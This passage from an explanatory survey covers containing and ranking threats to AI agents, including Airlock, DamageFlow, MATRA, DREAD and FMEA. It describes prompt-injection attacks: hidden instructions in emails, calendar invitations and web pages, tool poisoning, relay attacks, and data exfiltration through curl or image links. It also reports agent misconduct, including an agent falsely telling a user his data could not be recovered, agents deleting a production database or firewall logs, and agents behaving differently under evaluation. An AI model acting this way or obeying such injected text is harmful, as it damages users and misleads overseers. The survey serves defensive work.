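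The proof concerns permissions, and bad data can spread without violating any. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a smart-home service. A planning agent writes a schedule for the devices, and an assistant reads it, answers users' questions and controls a lamp on request. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule. After the assistant read it, every later turn of the conversation drew on the corrupted memory.

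They raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, 15 of 81 tasks were affected and seven bad lamp commands had gone through. The table shows what happened to the 13 bad commands still to come under different responses.

| Response to the alarm | Bad lamp commands after it | Answers based on bad data | Automation commands that still ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
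| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule was not enough because the assistant had already taken in its contents, but blocking every device stopped more than necessary because the automation agent was not at fault.

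Airlock tries to avoid both errors by recording what every agent reads. Messages, shared files and device commands pass through a monitor on each machine. When an alarm identifies a faulty output, the system marks whatever has read it since, then whatever has read that, and so on. Full quarantine pauses everything marked. The optimised cut looks for the least disruptive set of permissions to withdraw that will separate the marked work from protected actions, considering only withdrawals that can take effect in time. In the smart home, this cut removed the assistant's permission to use the lamp but let the assistant keep talking to users.

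The last row of the table shows the drawback of that. The researchers had chosen not to protect the assistant's answers, and after the late alarm none of them were correct. Full quarantine prevented the bad answers by stopping the assistant from answering at all, and in this small service stopping the whole team had the same effect. The optimised cut did better in a larger test with real lamps in four rooms, where only one question in six concerned the corrupted booking and the assistant answered the other five correctly.

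Airlock's advantage is clearer in workflows where data passes between teams. Cancelling just the faulty agent through Google's A2A, a standard for communication between agents, prevented further harm in only 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but kept none of the healthy work that was at risk. Rolling the workflow back to an earlier state with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, also prevented harm, but it kept only 16% of the work without redoing it and repeated 25 external actions. For the refund company, a repeated action could mean paying a customer twice. Both versions of Airlock prevented further harm in all 42 runs; one kept a median of 83% of the work and the other kept 100%.

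These results depend on conditions that a real deployment may not meet. Airlock cannot reverse the seven lamp commands that went through before the alarm. The researchers also assume that faulty agents don't try to evade the monitor, and that the alarm correctly identifies where the fault began. When the alarm showed only a later symptom, the system ranked the true origin second in all 36 test runs, and in one workflow none of nine runs was clean. The central coordinator also performs poorly beyond about ten agents, and in a stress test with 63 agents only one of 22 runs was clean. By comparison, roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face attack, which Zhan and colleagues cite as motivation.

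### DamageFlow and its Blast Radius Score

An inventory gives an upper limit on damage, but it doesn't show how much of that damage an agent causes when it fails. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a benchmark called DamageFlow to measure this. Most security tests of agents record only whether an attack succeeded, so drafting a wrong message and deleting a repository can both count as a success.

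DamageFlow runs agents in sandboxes with simulated email, document search, a code repository and a registry of tools. Its design also specifies calendar, customer-record and file-system environments, which have not yet been built. The attacks include indirect prompt injection, tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool's description), tool shadowing (using a hostile tool to interfere with the use of a trusted one) and relay attacks (getting one agent to pass a malicious instruction to another).

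The benchmark scores a run by comparing the state of the environment before and after it. For the refund agent, this would mean comparing the ledger, the account records and the outbox. The agent's own explanation does not affect the score, which is sensible given that Replit's agent wrongly told its user that his data could not be recovered. However, reading a confidential file changes nothing, so the comparison will miss it unless the environment also logs reads or the agent later sends the contents somewhere.

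The Blast Radius Score breaks each unauthorised effect down into four parts:

- resource sensitivity, or how much the affected data or system matters;
- action impact, or what the agent did to it;
- propagation, or how far the effect spread;
- recovery cost, or what it takes to put things right.

In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but the agents' scores differed by a factor of 89. The public abstract doesn't give the formula or the weights, and no full paper appears to be available, so outsiders can't recompute that factor.

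Two imaginary refund agents show why the missing formula matters. Each fails in 20 of 100 attacks. Agent A can see only the account of the customer who wrote to it, and all 20 of its failures are wrong replies. Agent B has the shared billing key. In 19 of its failures it sends a wrong reply, and in the other it emails the customer list to a stranger. If each of the four parts is rated from 1 to 5, a wrong reply might get 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the leak 5, 4, 3 and 5. All of these numbers are illustrative.

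| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Total if the four ratings are multiplied | 20 × 2 = 40 | 19 × 2 + 300 = 338 |
| Total if the four ratings are added | 20 × 5 = 100 | 19 × 5 + 17 = 112 |

Agent B is more than eight times worse under multiplication but only 12% worse under addition. On this scale, addition could never produce more than a fivefold gap between two agents that fail equally often. DamageFlow's 89 is good evidence that large differences in damage don't show up in success rates, but the measured size of those differences depends partly on a formula that outsiders can't inspect.

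The same researchers propose BlastGuard, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It infers from the user's request which permissions the task needs and grants only those. It also tracks where untrusted text has gone and checks each call that would change something. The checks include a dry run, a set of policy rules, credentials with limited scope and a log for rolling changes back. If a customer asks about one charge, BlastGuard should give the refund agent access only to her account, so that an instruction hidden in her email can't open other customers' accounts.

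In the pilot, BlastGuard reduced unauthorised damage and kept 87.5% benign task utility, a measure of how well the agent does ordinary work. The abstract doesn't give the agents' utility without BlastGuard, so BlastGuard may not account for all of the 12.5% shortfall. The researchers also score the calls BlastGuard blocked to estimate how much damage it prevented. This estimate is necessarily rough because an agent whose call is blocked may try something else.

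*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* measured a similar trade-off for agents that deal with system failures. Its full set of checks cut a blast measure from 0.736 to 0.145 but raised the number of steps the agent took to fix a problem from 2.4 to 4.7. The 2,250 runs used a simulator with a scripted stand-in for the agent's planning, and the paper used a different blast measure, so the results don't show which system is better.

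### Weights, and data nobody can make secret again

Every score of this kind depends on someone's judgement of what matters. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a tool a weight of 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads from outside services, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. If a team simply adds these up, an agent with 40 tools that only read internal data scores 20, the same as an agent with four tools for wire transfers. To avoid this, the paper replaces the plain sum with a bounded formula. The weights are still debatable. A tool that reads patients' records gets 0.5 and one that writes drafts gets 2.5, although only the records could do lasting harm if leaked.

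Measures that leave values out don't capture severity. *MemSentry* (2026), a system for detecting corrupted agent memory, divides the number of components an operation can reach by the total number. Anyone can check that fraction, but it counts a canteen menu and a payroll database equally. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines blast radius as a distance between the resources that two actions touch. Reading a database and deleting it involve the same resource, so the distance between them is zero. The paper states that this distance does not measure severity, but a reader who saw only the number could easily assume that it does.

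A team comparing two designs should therefore use the same formula for both and check whether their ranking changes when the weights do. It should also keep the plain facts (30,000 records, 48,000 dollars an hour, any email address) next to the score, so that a manager can dispute them without knowing the formula.

Leaked data needs to be measured separately. Recovery cost makes sense for a deleted database, which the company can pay to restore. After a leak, the chance of repair in the recoverability formula is zero, so better detection can only reduce how many more records leak. If a team still enters a finite recovery cost for lost secrecy, a leak of medical records can get the same score as an expensive but temporary outage. It is safer to record the number of people whose secrets the agent could expose as a separate figure, so that improvements elsewhere in the score can't offset it.

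## How do current methods score and rank threats?

A team can use an inventory of permissions to see how much damage each failure could do. If it has forty threats and time to deal with ten, it also needs to rank them. Most methods rate each threat for likelihood and impact, then combine the ratings into a score. The same threat can rank near the top of the list under one rule for combining the ratings and in the middle under another.

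### Working backwards from the harm

*MATRA* (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) adapts a general risk-assessment guide by NIST, the US standards agency, for use with AI agents (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026). It starts with harms to the business and traces each one back to the events that could cause it.

In one example, a developer runs a small online booking service alone, with help from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The agent can run commands on the developer's computer, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep long-term notes. It takes instructions through Telegram and also answers customers' support emails. It can query the live database shared by the booking site, the payment process and the reporting dashboard. Its sandbox is off, which is the default setting.

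The researchers list seven assets: login credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, the agent's memory, the agent software itself, the database and the service's customers. Customers are on the list because an attacker who controls the agent could send them fraudulent messages from an address they trust. The business owner then rates how much harm would follow from a loss of each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means a quick recovery, Moderate means a recovery that takes effort and extra resources, and High means major disruption or loss, with slow or impossible recovery.

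This produces nine harmful scenarios, eight rated High and one, poisoned long-term memory, rated Moderate. The Moderate rating is debatable because a planted note could lead the agent into several of the other eight scenarios. The researchers also pick four possible causes: a malicious customer with little technical skill, a competitor with moderate skill, an opportunistic outsider and an accident.

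### The easiest route and the hardest condition

Each scenario becomes the top of an attack tree. The next level lists the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve to cause the harm, and the level below that lists the routes to each objective in this system. To steal customer data, for example, an attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out.

Each route receives two ratings. One compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route demands, so an easy route is a High fit even for an unskilled attacker. The other is the chance that the route works despite the existing safeguards. A table combines them into the route's likelihood:

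| | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low fit** | Low | Low | Moderate |
| **Moderate fit** | Low | Moderate | High |
| **High fit** | Moderate | High | High |

The likelihood of the whole scenario is then:

```
likelihood = minimum over objectives of
             (maximum over routes of the route's likelihood)
```

The maximum reflects an attacker who takes the easiest route to each objective. The minimum reflects the need for every objective to succeed, so that the least likely one limits the whole attack. A second table combines this likelihood with the impact:

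| | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |
| **Moderate likelihood** | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| **Low likelihood** | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |

In the data-theft scenario, a malicious customer sends a support email whose attachment contains hidden instructions. The agent reads it, looks up other customers' records and sends them out, which it can do by email or with curl, a command-line program for web requests. It can also put the data into the address of an image in its Telegram reply, because the app fetches the image automatically. Without safeguards, both objectives are rated High and the score is 9.

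The developer could run the agent's commands in a container with no network access. This blocks curl, but the email tool runs outside the container, and Telegram still fetches the image. The easiest way out is still rated High, so the score stays at 9. If the developer also restricts email to approved addresses and strips suspicious links from the agent's replies, the researchers rate every way out as Low, and the score falls to 3. Manipulating the model is still rated High in both cases, because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

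| Scenario | Cause | Safeguard | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | Container sandbox | 9 | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | Container sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation | 9 | 3 |
| Booking site overloaded | Competitor | Limits on database queries | 9 | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted | Agent's mistake | Read-only database role | 6 | 3 |

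In the overload scenario, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page the agent reads. The agent then sends the database a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, the result would have ten billion rows.

The records can be corrupted without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out "unpaid" when it translates the request into a database command. It cancels every booking older than 90 days, customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment process tries to refund completed transactions. The researchers rate the chance of such a wrong command as Moderate, and the chance that it changes data as High because the agent has full write access. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate, which combines with a High impact to give a score of 6. A read-only role reduces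 the chance of changed data to Low and the score to 3. A container would not help, because the agent has to reach the database to do its work.

Taking the minimum helps developers focus on the condition they can control. Once every way of sending data out is rated Low, a better filter for malicious emails can't lower the data-theft score. This fits David C's advice to plan for injections that succeed.

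### What the scores leave out

The container closed one way out, but the developer's score did not improve. Nor would the score change for a team that closed four of five equally easy routes. Suppose an attacker has three independent routes that each work 30% of the time. The chance that at least one works is about 66%, but taking the maximum gives 30%. Taking the minimum overestimates the chance that several conditions all hold. If two independent conditions each hold half the time, both hold 25% of the time, but the minimum gives 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. They advise teams to look at all feasible routes as well, but leave a formal way of combining them to future work.

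The scores also make it hard to distinguish preventing harm from limiting it. The researchers present their safeguards as ways to limit an agent's blast radius, yet the impact stays High in every case and only the likelihood changes. This makes sense for the read-only role because the harm is corrupted records, which a read-only agent can't cause. It works less well for partial limits. If the developer lets the agent see only the records of the customer who wrote in, an injected email could expose one customer instead of thousands, but it is just as likely to succeed. The score would improve only if the developer also lowered the impact rating.

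Even then, the score alone would not show which rating had changed. A score of 3 can mean an unlikely theft of every customer's data or a trivial problem that happens all the time.

Because the lowest likelihood rating is Low, a High-impact threat can never score below 3. This keeps severe threats on the list, but the method can't distinguish an unlikely disaster from one that several further safeguards have made almost impossible. Eight of the nine scenarios are rated High impact, so likelihood alone determines the order of those eight. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) notes that a factor with the same value for every risk can't help to rank them.

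The score for the mistaken update also combines the likelihood of an accident with the impact of an attack, when both should describe the same event. The researchers' table of impacts rates database corruption High when an attacker causes it and Moderate when it is accidental, but their method gives each scenario the highest rating across all causes. With the Moderate rating, the mistaken update would score 4 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 3 with the read-only role. Moderate seems fair if the developer can restore a backup the same afternoon, and High if refunds have already gone out.

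The likelihood is also open to question. For accidents, the researchers replace the attacker's skill with the inherent chance of the mistake. If a team used the combination table here, a Moderate chance of a wrong command and no safeguard against it would give High. The case study instead treats the inherent chance as a ceiling, which gives Moderate. The ceiling is more sensible, because the absence of a safeguard doesn't make a model err more often, but the choice changes the result:

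| How the mistaken update is scored | Default | Read-only role |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 3 |
| With the accidental impact rating | 4 | 2 |
| With the combination table for likelihood | 9 | 6 |

The read-only role helps in all three versions, so it is well supported, but the threat's rank is much less certain. The data-theft score of 3 is also sensitive to the table. It holds only if every route for taking data out is at least moderately difficult for an unskilled customer. An easy route would still be rated Moderate even with strong safeguards, which would raise the score to 6.

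### Taking the highest of four harms

MATRA gives each scenario a single impact rating. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) rates financial, operational, safety and privacy harm separately and takes the highest. The paper adapts its method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, to assess attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that use "promptware", meaning prompts that work like malware. In many of its 14 attack scenarios, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, the assistant reads the title and follows the instructions.

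One such invitation made Gemini open the windows in a researcher's home. The researchers rate the financial harm as negligible and the operational harm as minor, since anyone can close a window. They rate the safety harm as severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy harm as critical because someone could photograph the resident. The overall impact is critical because their rule takes the highest rating. Averaging the ratings, with the five levels numbered from 0 to 4, would have made it only moderate. Taking the highest prevents a low rating in one category from offsetting a high one in another.

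For likelihood, the researchers do average the scores of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, with higher numbers meaning an easier attack. The middle column below shows the scores for a typical attack, and the last column shows them after Google or another developer adds the researchers' proposed combination of safeguards.

| Factor | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
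| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.5 (very likely)** | **1.17 (unlikely)** |

A five-by-five matrix then combines likelihood and impact. The table shows how many of the 14 threats received each rating.

| Risk rating | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
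| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

The four critical threats were opening the windows, streaming video of the victim over Zoom, stealing emails, and spreading a worm through victims' contacts. The researchers report that 73% of the threats were high or worse, although the counts give ten out of 14, or 71%.

The improvement depends on a narrow margin. "Unlikely" ends at an average of 1.2, and the new average is 1.17. The researchers assume that an attacker would need several months to get past the safeguards. If it took just under a month, preparation time would score 1 and the average would rise to 1.33. The attacks would then be "moderately likely", and all six medium threats would become high. The new scores are also estimates of what an attacker would need, and are not based on attacks on a system with those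 safeguards.

Averaging scores is a poor choice when an attacker must meet every condition at once. Suppose an attack needs a team of data scientists and equipment that only state-level actors own, but is easy in every other respect. Its scores of 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3 average 2, which rates it "likely". Taking the minimum, as MATRA does, would give it a 0.

As in MATRA, mitigation changes only the likelihood. Nassi and colleagues recommend letting users reverse the assistant's actions, but they leave this out of the post-mitigation scores because it doesn't prevent the attack. Yet their operational scale depends on how easily the user can reverse the harm. Under this approach, the 48-hour delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion would not lower the score.

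### Adding everything up

Microsoft developed DREAD, which scores a threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank 57 threats to systems that connect agents to tools through MCP. Each factor is worth up to 10 points. A threat is rated critical if its total is at least 40, high if it is at least 25 and medium if it is at least 11.

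Damage makes up only a fifth of the total, so other factors can easily outweigh it. These five threats all come out as medium:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Functional misuse of a tool | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Advanced tool poisoning | 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 21.5 |
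| Theft of a client secret from a database | 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 21.5 |
| Overbroad permissions | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 21 |

The two threats with a damage score of 8 rank below two with a damage score of 5, though their totals differ by only one point. The same thing happens with much larger gaps. Interception of a server's communications has a damage score of 5 and a total of 39.5, which the researchers rate as critical. Corrupted data has a damage score of 10 but a total of 27.5, so it is rated only high. In principle, a threat that does no damage could score 40 and be rated critical.

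On the damage scale, information disclosure scores 5, exposure of individuals' non-sensitive data scores 8, and destruction of data or loss of a system's availability scores 10. The scale has no separate step for sensitive data, so a reviewer might give leaked medical records a 5 and a temporary outage a 10.

The low score for overbroad permissions seems inconsistent with the PocketOS incident, in which a token with unnecessary permissions let an agent delete the production database. The researchers score the damage from this threat as information disclosure. Scoring it as destruction of data would have raised the total to 26 and the rating to high.

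DREAD also suits attacks better than accidents, because exploitability and discoverability measure how hard an attacker has to work. Huang and colleagues rate excessive agency as requiring advanced programming skills to exploit, but they define it as an overly autonomous model making unsafe or unauthorised decisions, which can happen without an attacker. The promptware factors have the same limitation, since an agent can misread an instruction without any special equipment or preparation.

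The ranking was still useful to the researchers, who needed to choose a threat for practical tests. They chose tool poisoning, which scored 46.5, and tried it on seven MCP clients. Its score is far enough above those of the medium threats that a difference of a few points would hardly matter. A team can't rely on the totals to choose between threats that score 21.5 and 22.5.

### Multiplying by detection

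Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method that has covered accidents from the start. According to *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), engineers list what a system must do, how each part could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. They then score severity, occurrence and detection, multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and propose remedies. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. Each scale usually runs from 1 to 10, so the risk priority number can range from 1 to 1,000.

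Here is how this might look for the refund agent, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong customer | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 |
| Customer list emailed to a stranger | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| The same leak, with an alert after sending | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

The first two failures tie, although one costs the company a small refund and the other exposes all its customers. The alert then moves the leak far below the wrong refund, even though the stranger still has the list. Krisper makes the same objection more generally, arguing that better detection can reduce the product sharply without reducing the hazard. Detection does reduce the harm if it comes early enough. If the company holds refunds for a day, an alert during that day can save the money. A team should therefore improve the detection score only for checks that come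 before the irreversible step.

The purpose of including detection is to raise the priority of hidden failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of deceptive alignment, where a model misleads its developers about its aims. The paper rates this as catastrophic, unlikely and extremely hard to detect, and concludes that the resulting score justifies substantial further work.

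Multiplication also assumes that the steps on each scale mean the same thing, which is often false. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy, reproduces a widely used set of scales. Moving from rank 1 to rank 2 on either the occurrence or the detection scale doubles the product. For occurrence, that move doubles the frequency of a failure, from 0.01% to 0.02%, but for detection it makes an undetected failure 20 times as likely, from 0.01% to 0.2%.

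In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) replace detection with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. They use the result to decide which failures a person should examine, with four severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. In 220 test runs of an agent system that checks accounting documents, their rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. This greatly reduced the work for human reviewers, but the monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones. Ranking could not correct for errors the monitors missed.

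### The case against risk matrices

Most of these methods depend on a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings for likelihood and impact into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One reason is that each cell covers a wide range of risks.

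Suppose the booking business uses MATRA's matrix and decides that Moderate likelihood starts at 10% a year and that Moderate impact means a loss of 10,000 to 100,000 dollars. A threat with a 12% annual chance of costing 12,000 dollars is Moderate on both scales and scores 4. A second threat, with a 9% chance of costing 900,000 dollars, combines Low likelihood with High impact and scores 3. The second threat ranks lower even though its average annual loss is 81,000 dollars, compared with 1,440 dollars for the first.

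Krisper retells an example that Cox and colleagues took from a US military standard. One system leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The matrix ranks the weekly leak higher, although the smaller leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Cox found that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Agents may well fit this pattern, since a poorly worded reply is presumably far more common than a deleted database.

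Ratings such as Low, Moderate and High are ordinal, so they show an order but not the distances between levels. Labelling them 1, 2 and 3 does not make High three times as large as Low, so the product of two labels has no clear meaning. Some researchers use the product only as a label, as in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), where it is used only to look up a cell in a matrix. This avoids claiming that a 6 is twice as risky as a 3, but someone still had to decide that a rare, severe threat and a frequent, minor one belong in the same category.

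OWASP includes a warning about ordinal scales in its own scoring system for agents, AIVSS. AIVSS starts with CVSS, a standard severity score for software flaws, and adds ten factors that can amplify an agent's risk. Ken Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

Raters also use the scales unevenly. Krisper cites findings that they tend to avoid the extremes, and a review in JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, lists this "centering bias" among the known deficiencies of risk matrices. In the MATRA case, by contrast, nearly every scenario is at the top of the impact scale.

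Krisper would abandon risk matrices, but Cox recommended only that people use them cautiously and explain the judgements behind them. Julian Talbot, who writes about risk management, stresses Cox's conclusion and adds that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example of how to define consequences.

Van hamme and colleagues defend coarse scales by arguing that anyone can audit the rating at each point of the tree. Such ratings do expose inconsistencies that a single overall judgement would have hidden. In their own paper, the accidental database error has a Moderate impact in one table and a High impact in another. The text of the promptware study describes both spam and disinformation as very likely and minor in impact, but the final ranking puts spam at medium and disinformation at low.

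*SkillVetBench* (2026) scores agent skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do, on five factors. Readers can check what a score means by clicking on a factor to see its four levels explained. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines an AI developer whose formula multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give a score from 1 to 64. The paper gives the developer 0% for defining its method precisely, partly because it was unclear how the developer chose the numbers that go into the formula.

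An audit can show that a team followed its rules, but not that its ratings are correct. Two reviewers may agree that a wrong database command has a Moderate likelihood and both be wrong. Van hamme and colleagues suggest using test results and operational logs to improve the estimates. Krisper wants teams to replace the ratings with ranges, such as a 1% to 20% chance of a loss between $5,000 and $200,000, and to simulate how often the total would exceed a given amount. For most agents these ranges would be very wide, because nobody has published general failure rates. But even a wide range shows a manager how little the team knows, unlike a rating of "Moderate". A team that keeps a matrix can see some of this uncertainty by moving each uncertain rating up or down one level. If two threats change places, the team should treat them as tied.

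## Should worst-case impact outrank likelihood?

If changing one likelihood rating can reorder the list, a team may prefer to ignore likelihood and start with whatever could do the most damage. The usual alternative is to rank threats by expected loss. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the standard formula for a system's total risk. It multiplies the yearly frequency f of each possible event by its cost c and adds up the results:

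```
R = sum of f(i) × c(i)
```

Suppose the refund company compares two threats. In threat A, the agent emails all 30,000 customer records to a stranger. In threat B, it pays wrong refunds every week. The figures are invented.

| | A: the leak | B: the wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one event | $5,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Frequency | 0.1% chance a year | 52 times a year |
| Expected loss a year | $5,000 | $104,000 |

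Ranking by worst case puts the leak first, since one leak costs as much as 2,500 weeks of wrong refunds. But the expected loss from wrong refunds is about 21 times that from a leak, so they come first if likelihood is counted.

The second ranking depends on the 0.1% chance of a leak. If the chance is above 2.08% a year, the expected loss from a leak exceeds $104,000 and the ranking reverses. A security lead asked for an honest estimate might say "somewhere between 0.1% and 5%", a range that includes 2.08%.

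Waiting for evidence won't help much. Even if the true annual chance were 2.08%, the company could easily go decades without a leak. It would need about 143 leak-free years before it could reject that figure at the usual 5% level. It could instead watch 143 agents for one year, but they would need to have similar permissions and face similar attackers.

### Why the worst case might come first

Those 143 years are a good reason to distrust likelihood estimates for new agents. Gutfraind and Bier consider a full probabilistic analysis impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list every possible outcome or say how often each will occur. Gutfraind (2023) points out in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* that experts in many fields already make critical decisions without calculating expected utility, which is the average value of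 the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Testing can only partly show how likely an agent is to fail. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. A failure rate measured before launch may therefore be wrong afterwards.

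Attackers make prediction harder still because they try another route when the company blocks the easiest one. Last year's frequency of attacks is therefore a poor guide to next year's. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people through deception, more than simple commands to override instructions. An estimate based on how well a filter catches those simple commands would already be out of date.

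This argument doesn't apply to accidents. An agent that misreads the refund policy isn't looking for the most expensive mistake, and the company can soon see from its ledger how often it pays the wrong customer. The estimate for wrong refunds is therefore much better than the one for the leak.

Another argument for putting worst-case impact first is that no defence can rule out prompt injection, as Van hamme and colleagues stress. OpenAI warns in *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*, a post about its browser agent, that a successful attacker could in principle do almost anything the user can do in a browser, including sending money and deleting cloud files. David C therefore recommends, in NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, that designers concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which are limits in ordinary program code that apply whatever the model outputs.

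This is a strong argument for limiting what an injected agent can reach, but a weaker one for ranking threats by damage alone, because a successful injection doesn't always lead to the worst outcome.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

On 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced the Australian-led guidance from six agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies conclude that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume AI agents may behave unexpectedly and plan accordingly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

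One of their scenarios shows why they emphasise access. A company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't authorised to delete the logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. The company could hardly have estimated how likely such a request was, but it could have withheld permission to change the logs.

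ASD's ACSC and its partners do not tell organisations to rank threats by their worst case. Their guidance puts safety ahead of efficiency, but that doesn't settle a choice between two safety problems, such as the leak and the wrong refunds. They also tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly, but they don't say how to weigh the three.

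The agencies are more specific about approvals, which in effect become stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe. They say a person should approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, with a person added when the stakes are high.

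ASD, the centre's parent agency, has since repeated that organisations should start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before they widen an agent's autonomy and privileges, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. This advice is useful for choosing a first project but less helpful to a company that already has forty threats on its list.

### Why worst cases make a poor ranking

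Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, argues that people who reason from worst cases act as if the worst outcome they can imagine were certain. He says they consider a decision's risks but ignore its benefits, and expect anyone who proposes something to prove that disaster is impossible, which nobody can do.

His most damaging objection is that worst cases can be used to support any position and its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without the plant, society might run out of power and collapse. The refund company could argue the same way about human approval. The agent might pay out a fortune without it, but requiring it might slow refunds so much that thousands of customers dispute their charges and the card companies cut the business off. Imagining these disasters doesn't help the company decide whether to require approval.

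Schneier also complains that worst-case thinking replaces what people know with what they can imagine. He was writing mainly about terrorism, where defenders know little about the attacker's plans. A company knows much more about its own agent because it can look up the agent's permissions.

He also wants people who propose a change to justify it over the status quo. For an agent, the change is usually a new permission. So whoever wants the agent to have the billing key should explain why it needs access to all 30,000 accounts, but they don't have to prove that a leak is impossible.

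Long lists of threats can also distort people's sense of risk, Schneier (2009) suggests in *Imagining Threats*. If science-fiction writers come up with 137 terrorist risks, people will believe there are more risks than they otherwise would, even if they know that 137 is absurd. He still thinks such brainstorming can lead to new insights. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, a guide for the software company's employees, tells them to assume worst cases to find threats, then rank the threats, trying to put the most likely and most damaging first. It warns that a flood of obscure threats would be distracting.

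Ranking by worst case also gives too little weight to frequent small losses. The wrong refunds will cost the company $520,000 over five years, but they would rank below every improbable disaster, so the company might never fix them.

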